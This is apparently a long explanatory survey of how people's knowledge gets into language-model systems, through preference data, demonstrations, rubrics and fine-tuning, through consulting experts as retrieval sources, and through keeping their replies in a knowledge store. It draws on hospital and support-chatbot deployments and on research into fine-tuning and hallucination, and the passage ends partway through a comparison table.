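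Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested pretrained models on a set of primary-school maths problems, and the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of one model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is less than half the information in 50,000 comparisons with 75% accuracy. But 50,000 comparisons might not achieve the same result, because the researchers found their programs by trying many methods on training data and counted only the length of the finished program. Also, most of the information an annotator provides is about distinctions that happen to come up, and much of it will be redundant.

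The last few points of performance also require much larger programs. The same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kB, and far larger programs barely improved on that. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, the maths score stopped rising only when the program reached about 6 GB. The evidence supports the hypothesis well for getting a good result with a small program, but much less well for getting the best result.

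### Demonstrations, corrections and rubrics

People can give a model more than a preference. The table shows rough upper limits for one judgement, with sizes chosen for illustration.

| What the person supplies | Information at most | Can it supply a fact the policy would never write? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two of the policy's outputs | 1 bit | No |
| Ranking of nine of the policy's outputs | 18.5 bits | No |
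| Pointing to the one wrong line in 100 | 6.6 bits | No |
| Rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria | 10 bits per graded reply, plus the text of the criteria | Only to the grader |
| Correction | Depends on how much text changes | Yes |
| Demonstration of 150 tokens | About 300 bits | Yes |

A demonstration carries −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model assigns to its text, so less likely text carries more. A token with a probability of one in four carries 2 bits, and 150 tokens averaging 2 bits each carry 300. Matching that would take about 1,600 comparisons with 75% accuracy.

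Most of those 300 bits describe the pharmacist's wording, which the assistant doesn't need to copy. Some properties are also hard to demonstrate. Liu and colleagues point out that tone, politeness and creativity rarely have a single correct form, so preferences suit them better.

Another weakness of demonstrations is that they contain only positive examples, so a learner can settle on a wrong rule that fits all of them (Goldberg, 2023). An assistant trained on ten replies that mention kidney function might start adding a kidney warning to every drug, and no demonstration would contradict it. If the assistant writes its own reply about an eleventh drug, the pharmacist can reject it and reveal the mistake.

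A **correction** has some of the advantages of both. It starts from something the assistant wrote, so the pharmacist spends her effort on an error the assistant really makes, and she can add a fact it would never have produced. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related theoretical argument that on-policy distillation is preferable to straightforward imitation when expert feedback is noisy. In on-policy distillation, a model learns from a teacher's assessment of the model's own outputs.

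With **process labels**, an annotator judges each step of a piece of work separately. The Decoder, a news site, reports an example from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which 100 lines of code contain a single error. If the annotator rejects the whole program, training may penalise the 99 good lines along with the bad one. Marking the bad line lets training target it, but doesn't supply the correct code.

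Experts can write **rubrics**, the criteria behind rubric rewards. HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians. For the nurse's question, the pharmacist might spend a few minutes writing "allows drug B" and "limits it to adults with normal kidney function", and these criteria can then help to grade thousands of drafts.

The criteria contain the committee's decision, but if only the grader sees them, the model has to write the rule before it can earn reward for it. A rubric is therefore much better at enforcing facts the model sometimes gets right than at introducing new ones. A hospital that wanted to teach the model a new fact by training would do better to turn the criteria into demonstrations.

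### Training on answers the model does not know

Demonstrations can introduce facts, but they may also teach a model to make things up, as Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset pairs a request for the title of the *Star Wars* film about Han Solo with the reply "Solo". If the model learned the answer in pretraining, the example teaches it to use what it learned. If it did not, the same example trains it to give confident answers it has no basis for. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which case applies, because they don't know what the model has learned.

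Leo Gao had made a similar argument about behaviour cloning (training by imitation) in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask clarifying questions. A model that copies this habit but lacks her knowledge has to guess what she knew, and then acts as confidently as she did. Gao stressed that the model gives no sign that anything was missing when it fails this way.

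Goldberg restricts the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, so it doesn't apply to tasks such as summarising a supplied text. He also explains why reinforcement learning should help. When a policy makes up its own answers, most of them are wrong and get low scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −3. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

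The scheme still faces two obstacles. Training can't reward "I don't know" if the policy never writes it, so demonstrations have to introduce the phrase first. The scheme also depends on how much better one answer is than another, and Schulman noted that a reward model trained on rankings gives a poor signal of this.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the worry in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

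The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Longer training was harmful. In the extreme case, where every training fact was unknown, accuracy on test questions the model had previously answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

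Across all the datasets, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown, memorising that half costs about 4 points. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer. It answered only a little over half of them, though.

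They also found that fine-tuning on facts the model got right only some of the time gave better results than fine-tuning on the facts it knew best, 43.6% against 40.5%, mainly because the model became better at recalling other half-known facts. Selecting facts this way is useful, and it affects more than style.

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short factual questions. Teaching the model unfamiliar facts about places could also lower its accuracy on unrelated types of question, such as who founded what. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds, as Schulman had predicted.

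In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the main cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite older ones that the model represents in a similar way. They taught models invented facts, some about places with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and some about places with random codes for names. Realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while a million facts about random codes caused almost none. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If the damage came from a habit of answering, both kinds of name should have caused it.

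This is good evidence against the habit account for the errors Kaplan and colleagues measured, which were wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly before. Schulman also worried about questions the model could never answer, where it ought to admit ignorance, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this. If interference is the cause, a hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on the rule for drug B should check the assistant's answers about similar drugs first.

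The interference account also suggests remedies. In the main experiment, which used a model with 1.5 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on previously known facts by about 15 points. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF, cut that drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On a more realistic set of instructions and replies, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

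Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide better evidence for Schulman's concern about admitting ignorance. They took 3,468 human-written replies and removed the claims that a pretrained model could not recall. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the pretrained model answered each one twice. Becker and colleagues kept the claim if the answers to at least two questions supported it and no more than two questions drew a contradiction. About 79% of the factual claims passed. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight model on the edited replies and asked it for biographies of 500 people:

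| Fine-tuned on | Refusals out of 500 | Claims that evidence supported | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original replies | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own answers, for factual prompts | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Replies without the claims it could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing unfamiliar claims made the model refuse far more often, and nearly all of the new refusals were about people the ordinary version had made things up about. The model also lost about half of its supported claims. On a second test, whose 500 subjects came from fields such as computing, finance and geography, it also refused some questions about well-known subjects. Training on the model's own answers did not help, probably because those answers contained errors.

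Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with researchers at OpenAI, argues that pretraining encourages them too. If so, choosing demonstrations carefully could reduce the problem but not remove it. For later training, the talk recommends penalising errors more heavily than "I don't know", which is close to Goldberg's advice.

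Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers tried to keep its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining more suitable than supervised fine-tuning for adding new facts. Further pretraining makes little sense for one sentence from one pharmacist, so retrieval is the better choice there.

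## Consulting a person as a retrieval source

Retrieval would be the best way to get the pharmacist's sentence about drug B to the nurse, except that ordinary retrieval searches documents and nobody has written the sentence down. Human retrieval deals with this by adding people to the sources a system can query. An exchange counts as human retrieval if it meets four conditions:

1. A running system is working on an answer to somebody's request.
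2. The system sends a question to a person.
3. The person composes a reply containing information that the answer depends on.
4. The software puts this reply in the model's context before the model produces the answer.

Xu and colleagues call this "human-in-the-retrieval". They treat a database or document store as a passive source, which can only return what is already stored in it, and an expert as an active source, whom the system reaches through an "expert input call". For each query, a planning step decides whether to search the database, query an outside service or consult the expert.

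Experts are worth including because they have undocumented knowledge. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge "tacit", whether it is hard to put into words or simply hasn't been written down. Consulting an expert works well when she can easily state what she knows, but may fail when she can't. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) points out that asking experts relies on their ability to verbalise their reasoning. The paper's alternative is to have a language model infer the knowledge from experts' decisions.

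*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) uses "active" differently, to mean that the system, which still draws on documents, decides when to search and what to search for as it writes.

### Search engines for people

Software sent questions to people long before language models could. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine* (Horowitz and Kamvar, 2010) describes Aardvark, a service that took a question by email, instant message, text or voice and sent it to the friend or friend of a friend who seemed most likely to know the answer. The technical problem was to find the right person rather than, as in web search, the right document.

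Patterson's (2010) lecture slides, *Social Search*, compare web search to a library, where people go for facts and trust a source for its authority, and Aardvark to a village, where people go for opinions, advice and experience and trust someone they know. A hospital needs a mixture of the two, because the nurse needs a fact that only a person can supply, but the pharmacist's position matters more than whether the nurse knows her.

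*CrowdSTAR* (2014) proposed a way to route tasks to people across online communities. It cites a study in which people could use a search engine, a social network or both, and posted a question to their network for 20% of their information needs. It adds that searching only the asker's own contacts can work for personal questions but may work less well for those that need broader expertise. Google, which owned Aardvark, announced in 2011 that it would close the service.

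Another approach needs no central index of who knows what. In *Query Answering via Decentralized Search* (2020), an expert who can't resolve a query forwards it to one of her contacts, using only what she knows about them, and this repeats until the query reaches someone who can. Hospital staff do much the same when they say "ask Maria, she was at that meeting". The paper studies which kinds of network make this forwarding efficient.

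### One call, step by step

Suppose the nurse types "out of A, ok to give B?" and the assistant is able to message staff. The retriever finds the protocol for drug A. By the usual measure this is a successful search, because the passage is about the right drug and matches the question closely. The system has to notice that the passage nevertheless leaves the question open. (When a system should go on to interrupt somebody is a separate problem.)

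The system then has to choose a person to ask. A staff directory lists job titles, but "senior pharmacist" doesn't show who attended the committee. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that finds the right person by asking employees. Its task was to describe a company's data table, starting from only the table's name and columns. It had the organisation chart but no record of who knew what. It started with junior employees, to avoid bothering their superiors, and whenever somebody mentioned a colleague who might know, it moved that colleague to the top of its list. After each reply it rewrote the description, scored it out of 10, and used the gaps to form its next question.

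The agent recovered all the information about the table in 94.9% of 864 simulated runs. It could do this without speaking to the one specialist who had known it all at the start, because parts of her knowledge had spread to colleagues. But language models played the employees, and the simulation spread knowledge between them using a model of how diseases spread. The runs also took more than 300,000 interactions, or about 350 each. Many of those were the agent's own reasoning steps, but real employees would probably still find the agent tiring to work with.

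A system could message the whole pharmacy instead of choosing whom to ask. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the equivalent in *Talk to Right Specialists*, using specialist question-answering programs that each had their own documents. When a central program put every question to all of them, it answered 67.8% correctly and took 73 seconds per question. When it consulted only the relevant ones, it answered 83.0% correctly in 13 seconds. Asking every specialist meant waiting for the slow ones, and the irrelevant replies made the answers less accurate. The researchers told the central program which specialists to consult, so 83.0% is the accuracy with perfect selection. The result may not carry over fully to people, because a pharmacist with nothing to contribute can stay silent.

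The question has to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the conversation. "Ok to give B?" is clear enough to the nurse but not to a pharmacist who comes to it cold. A better version is: "The ward is out of drug A, and the written protocol names no substitute. Has the committee approved drug B, and for which patients?" Asking "for which patients" matters because a yes-or-no question may get only a "yes", without the kidney exception. Even specialists commonly leave out context, as Xu and colleagues noticed in scientists' questions to Magda Copilot, a tool they built for exploring research data.

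While the pharmacist is busy, the software has to keep the nurse's request open and tell her that it has asked someone. It also needs a plan in case the pharmacist doesn't reply, such as trying a second pharmacist or telling the nurse that the protocol doesn't cover B.

Suppose the reply is "yes if kidneys fine, adults only". That makes sense only alongside the question, so the software might rewrite it as "Drug B may replace drug A in adults with normal kidney function" and add the pharmacist's name and the time. If the rewrite drops "adults", the assistant will give a wrong answer and attribute it to her. Xu and colleagues expect systems to need tools for refining what experts write, and they recommend logging the original query, the expert's contribution and the final output so that somebody can later trace where a mistake was introduced.

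The model can now answer with both the protocol and the pharmacist's statement in its context. Ideally, it tells the nurse which parts of the answer came from each source, since she may want to treat them differently.

Simple software for consulting people leaves out most of these steps. The documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, describes a "human" tool that a model can call like a calculator or a search engine. By default, the tool prints the model's question on the command line and returns whatever somebody types. In one example, the request is for the surname of the user's friend Eric. The model calls the tool, receives "Zhu", and outputs "Eric's surname is Zhu." The tool has no step for choosing whom to consult, so the question goes to whoever is at the keyboard, who in this example seems to be the person who made the request.

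In a second example, the model is helping to attribute a quotation and asks the human twice, but gets unhelpful replies, first a misspelt "veni, vidi, vici" and then "oh who said it". The model then turns to a web search, which finds Julius Caesar. It is easy to put a person in a search engine's place, but the person may misunderstand the request, so the system needs another source to fall back on.

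### How people differ from documents

| | Stored document | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually seconds | Seconds if she is waiting at a screen, otherwise perhaps hours or days |
| Cost of one more question | A little computing | Some of her time, on every occasion |
| Repeatability | The same search usually finds the same text | She may word it differently, forget part of it or change her mind |
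| Provenance | Author, date and version, if somebody recorded them | Her name and role, but not her grounds unless she gives them |
| Asking back | Impossible | She can ask about the patient before she answers |
| Unwritten knowledge | None | Whatever she knows and can express |

Xu and colleagues note that many retrievers use approximate search, so the same query can return different passages on different runs. This makes the difference in repeatability between people and programs smaller than it looks. However, a developer can fix a program's random seed and test it again under identical conditions, which is impossible with a pharmacist.

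Provenance is easier to check when the source is a document. The nurse can open a protocol that the assistant cites, but if it cites the pharmacist, she can confirm from the log only that the pharmacist wrote the sentence. Somebody would have to ask another committee member to confirm that the committee agreed to it. Documents can also be checked before they enter the store. Xu and colleagues list several checks, including tests for missing fields, outdated versions and contradictions, and warn that these would usually take too long for sources the system consults live. They were writing about outside databases and web services, but the same difficulty applies to a message that a tired pharmacist sends at two in the morning.

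People can have more current knowledge than documents. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* notes that written accounts of expertise may already be out of date by the time an organisation shares them. For example, a pharmacist who was in a meeting this morning knows about a change made there before it appears in any document.

A person's ability to ask a question back is probably the least appreciated of these differences. A search returns its best match even if the question rests on a mistake. The pharmacist might reply, "Why is this patient on A at all?", which could help the nurse more than an answer would.

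### Borderline cases

Some exchanges resemble human retrieval without meeting all four conditions.

If the assistant asks the nurse, "Do you mean the tablet or the injection?", her reply clarifies the request but supplies none of the knowledge needed to answer it, so this is not human retrieval. If the assistant asks for the patient's latest kidney result and she reads it off the chart, this is human retrieval, because the answer depends on the fact she supplies. The user who makes a request can therefore also be a source for the answer.

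A system that uses a crowd platform may be consulting a person or retrieving documents. Xu and colleagues include these platforms as a second route to human knowledge, which a system would reach through a software interface. If the system posts a new question and a stranger writes a reply, all four conditions hold, although the system has less information about who is answering. *Social Search* (2022), a survey, notes that a user of a question-and-answer community can also avoid the wait by looking through existing questions, but a system that does this is retrieving documents.

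For the same reason, finding a forum post through search doesn't count as human retrieval, even if an excellent pharmacist wrote it. She was writing about another patient, and a search doesn't let the system ask her whether the post applies to this one. If the system posted a follow-up question and she replied, that would be human retrieval.

A reviewer who approves a finished draft is not a retrieval source, because her approval comes after the model has produced its answer and gives the model no new content. If she instead sends the draft back with the note "only with normal kidney function" and the model uses it to write a new answer, she is a retrieval source in that second round.

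The hardest case is a person who picks the documents. In *Symbiotic RAG* (2025), users see retrieved passages in their original place on the page and click to include or remove them, and the model answers from the selection. The user's judgement shapes the context, but every sentence in it comes from a document, so the user is acting as part of the retriever and not as a source. This helps when the software ranks the right passage too low, but it wouldn't help in the nurse's case, where no passage contains the answer.

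### A mixture of retrievers with simulated experts

The experiment that refers most directly to humans as retrievers is also about picking documents. Kalra, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MoR*, started from the observation that different search methods succeed on different questions. Their system, a "mixture of retrievers", sends each question to all of its retrievers and combines their scores for each document:

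combined score(document) = Σ weight(retriever, question) × score(retriever, document)

The sum runs over the retrievers, and each one's scores lie between 0 and 1. The weights change from question to question, and the system has to set them without knowing the right answer. Roughly, it converts the documents into vectors, groups them into clusters, and gives more weight to a retriever if its top 20 documents are closely related to one another and fit clearly into the clusters. A mixture of eight fairly small automatic retrievers scored 3.9% higher than the best of the larger retrievers it was compared with.

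Kalra and colleagues then added four simulated experts, in medicine, psychology, computer science and other engineering. For a question in its own field, each expert ranked the correct documents first and the rest by their relevance to the correct ones. For any other question, it returned the documents in random order.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the question is medical, and the medicine expert gives the correct document 1.0 and a wrong one 0.3. The other three score at random, giving the correct document 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights of 0.25, the correct document scores 0.40 and the wrong one 0.68. If the medicine expert has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the correct document scores 0.76 and the wrong one 0.45.

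The system did find such weights. It gave experts average weights of 0.6 in medicine, 0.8 in psychology and computer science, and 0.7 in engineering on questions in their own fields, and mostly 0.1 or less on questions outside them. The next table gives the resulting search quality on a scale where 100 means all the correct documents come first.

| Sources | Medicine | Psychology | Computer science | Engineering |
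|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, equal weights | 71.2 | 53.5 | 40.0 | 66.2 |
| Four experts and automatic retrievers, weighted | 87.2 | 91.5 | 94.1 | 94.3 |

The averages are about 57.7 and 91.8, which is the 58.9% relative gain that Kalra and colleagues report over the experts alone. This gain is weaker evidence for the weighting than it may appear. The baseline gives three random lists the same weight as one perfect list, so almost any sensible weighting should beat it. The better row also includes the automatic retrievers, so the gain can't be attributed to the weights alone. And since each expert was perfect in her own field by construction, sending each question only to the right expert should have scored 100.

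The larger doubt is whether the weights would work on real people. A random list is easy to spot because its documents have little to do with one another, but a real engineer who answers a medical question will probably choose a sensible-looking set on one topic, which may be the wrong one. The method measures how well the documents fit together, and they can fit together very well even when the person is confidently wrong. Kalra and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test with potential for estimating how far to trust human sources, which seems about right.

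### Real experts in Minecraft

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) used real people as experts, who wrote replies in their own words. The setting was Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. An agent trying to make a stone pickaxe can fail because it doesn't know the rule that mining stone requires a pickaxe. It can also know the rule and still wander on the surface looking for stone, when an experienced player would dig down. Wang and colleagues argue that a game wiki could supply the rule, but not the observation that this particular agent is wandering on the surface.

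In their system, AHCE, a language model breaks the task into smaller steps, and a second program, which sees only the game's images, carries them out. If a step takes too long, it counts as a failure and the agent tries to correct itself. After more than three consecutive failures, a separate language model consults the expert. It reasons about the problem and sends the expert a query, as it would to a search tool. After receiving a reply, it can ask again before it writes a corrected plan, which the software adds to the planner's instructions.

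The model that conducts the dialogue learned to do so through reinforcement learning on multi-step factual questions. None of these questions concerned Minecraft, so any gain should come from how the model asked and how it used the replies.

Wang and colleagues recruited 10 people who had played Minecraft before. Each took part in one trial of 15 tasks, in newly generated worlds. They compared the results with those of the same agent working alone, and with those of a simpler setup in which the person read a log of the agent's actions and the agent used the advice as given.

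| | Medium tasks completed | Human time per medium task | Hard tasks completed | Human time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | None | 10% | None |
| Person reads the log and advises | 86% | 81.0 s | 68% | 310.1 s |
| AHCE, 7-billion-weight model | 94% | 57.2 s | 78% | 122.3 s |
| AHCE, 32-billion-weight model | 96% | 32.7 s | 82% | 79.4 s |

On easy tasks, every version succeeded every time and never needed help. Success rose from 64% to 96% on medium tasks and from 10% to around 80% on hard ones, so the headline gains of 32% and nearly 70% are percentage points. With the larger model, people's time made up 7.5% of the total time on medium tasks and 6.3% on hard ones.

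The second row is the most informative. On hard tasks, access to a person raised success by 58 points, even when she had to work from a raw log. Better questions and better use of her replies added another 14 points with the larger model and cut her time by about three quarters. If expert time is scarce, the dialogue model may be more valuable for the time it saves than for the extra successes.

The time figures don't include the wait before the expert sees the query. Timing started when the expert began to read it, and the participants had set aside time for the experiment. A hospital would also have to count this wait, which could be much longer than the 79 seconds the pharmacist spends on the message.

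Wang and colleagues also did not test an agent with access to a Minecraft wiki, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain required a person. The rule about pickaxes is certainly in print, and advice to dig down for stone is easy to find. The experiment shows that a stuck agent can make good use of a short conversation with someone who knows the subject. It was not designed to test knowledge that exists only in one person's memory, such as what a committee said about drug B.

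## Keeping a human answer: knowledge store or weights

The pharmacist's answer helps one nurse. To avoid asking the pharmacist the same question next week, the hospital has to keep the answer, either as an entry in its knowledge store or by training the model on it. The systems described below all use a store. Much of the work is rewriting a hurried message to one person so that it is correct for other people.

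### From a reply to an entry

The pharmacist wrote "yes if kidneys fine, adults only". The software that made the expert input call can save this answer with the question, her name and the time, but it can't save what she tells the nurse in the corridor. People also fail to pass on things they have learned. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a nurse-midwife who watched a video about ectopic pregnancy because a chatbot had sent her a question about it. She never sent an answer because writing it up would have taken too long.

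Saving her reasons also helps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard record for cases where a person edits an AI system's draft. The record contains the exact changes, the person's reason and a signed approval, in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. The protocol is still a draft. For drug B, a reason such as "committee decision, missing from the minutes" would be more useful to a later editor than the edited sentence alone.

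Somebody then has to check whether the reply should go into the store. In *CataractBot*, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe how an eye hospital in Bangalore does this. CataractBot is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about cataract surgery using the hospital's documents. A doctor reviews each medical answer and corrects it if necessary, and a patient coordinator does the same for answers about scheduling or insurance. At 8 pm every day, a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and answers, decides which ones belong in the store, and edits them. At 3 am the software adds the approved ones to a document that the model is instructed to prioritise.

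The editing is substantial. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a later and longer deployment in which the surgeon approved 205 of 290 answers and changed about half of those, mostly by adding information. The stored answers were on average 84% longer than the originals. The surgeon sometimes replaced specific dates, times or staff names with wording that would apply to any patient.

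After the same treatment, the pharmacist's six words might become this entry:

- **Question:** The ward is out of drug A. Can we give drug B instead?
- **Answer:** Yes, for adults with normal kidney function. The approval does not cover anyone else.
- **Basis:** Decision of the protocol committee, reported by the senior pharmacist on 2 April and confirmed by another member.
- **Applies to:** This hospital only.
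- **Depends on:** The written protocol for drug A.
- **Review date:** 2 April next year.

The software indexes the entry by converting it into a vector, like any other passage. CataractBot stores the question with the answer, which should help the search because the next nurse's question will probably resemble the first nurse's more than it resembles a formal rule. Some designs keep people's feedback in an auxiliary store and search it alongside the main documents. Staff can inspect all the human additions in one place or switch them off, but somebody still has to decide which text takes precedence when the two stores conflict.

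A week later, a nurse on another ward types "no A left, is B fine? pt is 15". The retriever finds the entry, and the model can reply immediately that the approval covers only adults.

In October, the committee issues a new protocol telling wards to use drug C when drug A runs out, and drug B only if they have no C either. Somebody adds the protocol to the store, so a search can now return both it and the April entry. The April entry may well rank higher because it is worded like a nurse's question, and an instruction to prioritise experts' entries would favour it further.

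The "depends on" field can prevent this if the software uses it. When somebody replaces the protocol for drug A, the software lists every entry that depends on it, and a pharmacist revises or withdraws each one. The hospital should remove a withdrawn entry from the search index but keep a dated copy, so that it can check later what the assistant told nurses over the summer.

### Results from four systems

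The 24-week deployment of CataractBot is the best evidence here that stored replies improve later answers. During the deployment, 318 patients and people accompanying them sent it 1,992 messages. Sachdeva and colleagues report that medical staff marked 65.6% of its answers "accurate and complete" in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four, an improvement of 19.02 percentage points.

Doctors and coordinators made these judgements about real answers, but there was no second chatbot with a fixed store for comparison. The staff might have become more lenient, especially as approving an answer took one tap and rejecting it meant writing a correction. Later patients might also have asked easier questions. But at least part of the improvement is probably real, because "I don't know" replies also fell, by 7.84%, and that figure doesn't depend on the staff's leniency.

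ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in Rajasthan, got much less from its experts. When it finds no answer in its store, it forwards the question to several nurse-midwives and waits until at least three agree. Doctors on the research team approve any additions to the store. In 107 days it forwarded 264 questions and got agreed answers to 19 of them, which took about 59 hours on average. By then the health workers had usually found the answer elsewhere.

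Work done before launch probably improved the store more. The project's partner organisation collected 197 questions that health workers often ask and found 76 that the chatbot could not answer, so the team added documents on those topics.

Ramjee and colleagues also tested ASHABot's accuracy before the field trial. Two doctors scored its answers at 94% and 85%. A language model compared 50 answers with ones that health professionals had written independently and gave scores from 88% to 96%, depending on the profession. These figures reflect the original documents and do not measure the quality of replies that nurse-midwives added later.

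*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that uses ordinary support work to look for knowledge missing from the documentation. One program drafts an answer to each support ticket using only the documentation. An engineer resolves the ticket, and a second program compares the two replies. In one case, a user's long analysis job had disappeared. The first program suggested plausible causes, but the engineer knew that a scheduled patch had restarted the machine and that the restarted job had then hit a time limit that no document mentioned. The patch was a one-off, so only the time limit is worth adding to the documentation. A third program drafts the missing text, and a person has to approve it before publication.

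Over 43 days the system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. To test the repairs, Masoero had the program answer 35 of the tickets again with the same model and instructions but the updated documentation. Three language models, not told which answer was newer, preferred the newer one in 71.4% of cases. One human judge, the author, preferred it in 74.3%. With only 35 pairs, the models' true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

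The test also used the same tickets that had revealed the gaps, so it doesn't show whether the new text helps with related questions. Only 11 of the 92 gaps came up in more than one ticket. More would recur over a longer period, but a team should have some reason to expect a question again before spending an expert's time on polishing the entry.

An assistant can fail to give an answer that is in its knowledge store. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) studied a support assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers for researchers. For each poor answer, their software checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough information and whether the store did. If the store had enough but the passages didn't, the search failed. If neither had enough, somebody needs to write a new page.

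Much of the evidence for this diagnosis comes from language models, so Jiang and colleagues checked it against human experts on 150 answers. The software agreed with the experts on 108 answers at first and on 123 after the researchers revised its rules. In a separate test, the researchers listed the facts that good answers needed and found that the store already contained 76% of those the search had failed to return. Asking an expert again for these stored facts would have wasted her time, and adding a second copy to the store could have created a conflict later.

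Adding knowledge that really was missing helped, but only modestly. The assistant had no information on several AI coding tools, so the team drafted a page and had its owner approve it. Putting the page into the context raised the share of relevant facts used in the answers, measured by text matching, from 7.0% to 20.2%. An unrelated page of the same size gave 6.0%. The team then added the page to an offline copy of the store and had a language model judge how complete the answers were. On the four questions that the page covered, the score rose from 11.8% to 29.9% with one answering model and from 9.8% to 17.3% with another. Scores on the other 64 questions changed little.

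Four questions is a very small sample, and none of the knowledge changes had yet reached the live store. A good entry does not guarantee a good answer, because the assistant left out most of the facts even when it was given the page.

### Faults and their safeguards

During the CataractBot pilot, the senior surgeon approved an entry that gave the hospital's phone number with an extra digit. Ramjee and colleagues report that the chatbot gave this number to three people before anyone fixed it. A log of who received each entry would let the hospital contact those people.

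Storing an answer changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a pharmacist gives a wrong reply one time in 20, and 40 nurses need the same answer. If each nurse asks separately and the mistakes are independent, on average two will get a wrong answer, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If the hospital stores one reply, there is a 95% chance that no nurse gets a wrong answer and a 5% chance that all 40 do. The average is still two, but a single check now covers all 40 nurses. If that check catches four out of five mistakes, the average falls to 0.4. Checking a stored answer is worth far more effort than checking a reply that one person will read.

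The check can also be too demanding. ASHABot's rule that three nurse-midwives must agree left 93% of the forwarded questions unanswered. For drug B, confirmation from one other committee member would probably be enough, and to check a phone number, somebody only has to dial it.

**Stale entries** are harder to notice because the text stays the same when it stops being true. Masoero's system includes a registry that links documentation pages to the software they describe, and a program that checks the linked pages whenever the software changes. The program found no gaps during the 43 days, so its value is unproven. A hospital could link entries to protocols in the same way. Scheduled reviews would catch some of the outdated entries that the links miss, although a review in April would not have caught the change in October.

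Another partial remedy is to prefer newer text. ASHABot's developers told the model to do this after they found inconsistencies between government-approved documents, for example in doses. It's a sensible default, but a recent remark by one pharmacist shouldn't outrank an older decision by the committee, so each entry needs to include the authority behind it as well as the date.

**Conflicting entries** can arise even when every expert is competent. CataractBot told patients they could wash their hair in the bath 10 days after surgery, and one doctor approved this answer. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the surgeon in charge of the knowledge store added that version too. The chatbot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days" at different times, and doctors kept correcting it to whichever they preferred.

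Sachdeva and colleagues recommend showing the person who approves entries what the store already contains on the subject. They also suggest a separate section for each doctor, or a standard answer in which each doctor fills in the number of days. These two options suit differences of preference, since a patient can follow her own surgeon. They would be wrong for drug B, where the hospital has one rule and a conflict means that somebody is mistaken.

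A reply may contain **confidential knowledge**, such as a patient's name or a staffing problem that the pharmacist mentioned to explain a delay. Whoever rewrites the reply should remove anything that later readers don't need. If access to the entry must stay restricted, the software should check the user's permissions before the search, because once the text is in the context, the model may reveal it. Masoero's programs have the same access rights as the engineers they assist. They also turn internal tickets into pages for customers, so the person who approves each page has to look for confidential details as well as errors.

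Some answers are correct for one case only. CataractBot's surgeon left replies to questions such as when a particular patient should arrive for surgery out of the knowledge store. The pharmacist might approve drug B for a patient with poor kidney function because a specialist is monitoring him, and a careless rewrite would turn this exception into a general rule. The software could ask her, "Is this for all patients or only this one?" If her answer applies only to him, it belongs in his patient record.

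### Storing the reply or training on it

The hospital could instead turn the April entry into training examples and fine-tune the assistant on them. The two options compare as follows.

| | Entry in the knowledge store | Training on the same reply |
|---|---|---|
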